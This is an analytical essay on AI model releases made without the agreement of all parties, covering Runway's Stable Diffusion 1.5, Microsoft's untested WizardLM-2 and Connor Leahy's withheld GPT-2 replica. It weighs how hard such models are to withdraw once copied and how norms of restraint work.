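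Stability kept more control over the next release. In November 2022 it published version 2.0 on its own pages, under a licence that named it as a copyright owner. It had trained this model from scratch on images it had first filtered to remove sexual content.

### What happened when Runway took the model down

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion included links to child sexual abuse material. According to Fortune (2023), the report's author, David Thiel, thought legitimate sites should stop offering the older version of Stable Diffusion, especially where it had no safeguards, until it disappeared "from all but the darkest corners of the internet".

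Runway removed the model's page in late August 2024, 22 months after the release. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. A researcher had contacted Runway days earlier to ask why the model was still available.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), people and programs had downloaded version 1.5 from Hugging Face more than six million times in the month before, making it the most popular image generator on the site. It was still available on another site, Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it, and volunteers put it back on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face page for one such archive, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, links to a file with the same digital fingerprint as Runway's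 original.

It is hard to say how much of the misuse would have happened without Runway. Version 1.4 was already public and had been trained on the same image collection, so Stability's delay could not have kept that capability from anyone. If Runway had waited, Stability might have filtered the training images for version 1.5 as it did for 2.0. But one commenter expected people to avoid filtered versions, and this seems to have been at least partly right, since version 1.5 was still the most popular two years later. Its popularity may be explained just as well by its many add-ons and its ability to run on cheap hardware.

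### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published a language model without an approval that Microsoft requires. Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The model's original description, dated April 15, survives in a copy, Microsoft's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024).

The team apologised on April 16 in a message reproduced by Android Authority. The researchers said they hadn't released a model for months and didn't know the new process: "We accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". They had missed toxicity testing, which they said they were completing quickly. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to a report excerpted on Slashdot. The board tested whether a model would produce violent or disturbing content, among other harms.

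Several people had downloaded the weights in the meantime and uploaded them again, so 404 Media concluded that in practice nobody could ever remove the model from the internet. OctoAI, a company that ran models for paying customers, had put WizardLM-2 online within hours of its release, before its developer had finished checking it, and kept offering it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned".

The team said this was a mistake. Unlike Runway, which claimed it could publish without Stability, the researchers never claimed that they could publish without the board. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, so the team's account is the only one. The mistake was probably not very dangerous, because the team had fine-tuned the model from Mixtral-8x22B, which Mistral had already released openly.

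Such mistakes become likely when many teams can publish. If a company's teams release 100 models a year, and each time there is a 1% chance that someone forgets a required test, the chance that at least one model goes out untested that year is 63%. Training staff more might reduce the 1%. The company could also give only the reviewers the passwords to its public accounts, so that teams can't upload a model without their approval. That would have stopped the WizardLM team, but it wouldn't stop an employee who wanted to defy the board, because she could open her own account.

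### A student who decided not to publish

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI was then releasing in stages. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes about 200 hours of work by someone who had never used this type of model. He spent €600 to €800 of his own money. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its AI chips, through a free programme for researchers that he says required no rigorous qualifications.

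Leahy said he would publish the weights on July 1 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". In a long essay, he argued that OpenAI's caution was misplaced and that people who saw machine-written text early would learn sooner not to trust everything they read. He asked readers to tell him where he was wrong and promised to read every reply.

Leahy dates his announcement to June 6 and his change of mind, in a post called "The Hacker Learns to Trust", to June 13. Three OpenAI employees had talked to him for an hour and told him more about the possible dangers, but he still wasn't convinced. Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, persuaded him in conversation with an argument that was hardly about GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that someone will eventually build a model that really is dangerous, and that by then researchers need to be used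 to respecting each other's safety concerns, including ones that turn out to be wrong. If others mock or overrule anyone who delays a release, he argued, developers will compete to be less careful.

Leahy still stood by most of his first essay, and many of the people who wrote to him, perhaps a majority, had wanted him to publish. His estimate of GPT-2's danger moved only a little, but he changed his view of how much harm it would do to overrule another developer's decision. His case therefore differs from the standard remedy for the unilateralist's curse, in which people pool their evidence and correct their estimates.

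Meanwhile, his model had turned out to be poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models on three standard tests of text prediction, where lower scores are better.

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He admitted that he had made beginner's errors in measuring its quality and had acted rashly when he realised what he might have. If he had published in June, he would have released a model whose abilities he had badly overestimated, which is a safer mistake than underestimating them.

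The model's failure tempted Leahy to publish it, because he thought most of the danger had gone, though a sceptic could say he gave up very little by withholding a bad model. He held back partly because someone might use his weights as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because publishing would have undermined his argument about trust. He called the decision mostly symbolic, and he had already published his code and two smaller models.

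His restraint delayed a public replica by about two months, until the two Brown University graduates published theirs in August. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that since they had built it with no experience in language models, a great many other people could too. They also thought that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI still kept to its staged release schedule.

Anyone who can build the model can make the graduates' first argument, which makes it risky to act on. If five groups can replicate a model and each has a 30% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 83%. If one group decides never to publish, that chance falls only to 76%. Each group can truthfully say that its restraint would make little difference, but if all five hold back, nobody publishes. Leahy's appeal to shared norms was an attempt to persuade other groups to hold back too.

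Leahy announced what he intended to do, gave 25 days' notice, published his reasons and talked to the people who disagreed. Runway's partner, by contrast, apparently found out about the release from a public web page. Leahy's method is worth copying inside a lab, where an employee who thinks the lab is wrong to withhold a model could follow it internally and lose only time. If the model really was dangerous, though, a public ultimatum would also alert thieves that it exists.

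### Proven cases, mistakes and rumours

Only Runway's release clearly fits the definition of a unilateral release, because Runway claimed the right to publish and another party objected on the record. The two graduates published their own work and needed nobody's consent, even though they undid what OpenAI was trying to achieve.

Three other episodes are similar but do not clearly show one party releasing a model without the others' agreement. Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice because of misuse, not because a team had published it without approval. The suspicion that Mistral leaked Miqu on purpose remained a rumour. Microsoft came closer when it tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without review, but users never received the weights.

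A lab can't use a list like this to estimate how often to expect a unilateral release. Outsiders hear about releases that happen, but seldom about an employee whose colleagues talked her out of one or whose upload the lab's systems blocked. The public knows that Leahy changed his mind only because he had announced his plan.

The cases are an even worse guide to the harm such releases could do. Runway, the WizardLM team and the two graduates each published a model, and no catastrophe followed. At the usual 95% standard, three releases without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk as high as 63% per release. More importantly, nobody has shown that any of these models could have caused a catastrophe. People who publish an image generator against a partner's wishes might refuse to publish a model that could design a pathogen. A student who can be talked out of releasing a weak model might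 be harder to persuade if he had a strong one that people offered him money for.

The evidence from these cases about copying is more likely to apply to dangerous models. Strangers copied WizardLM-2 within hours, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available after its publisher decided to withdraw it. Governments and hosting sites would presumably pursue copies of a dangerous model much harder, and the largest models need hardware that few people own. But those best equipped to run such a model include the state agencies and criminal groups a lab would most want to keep it from.
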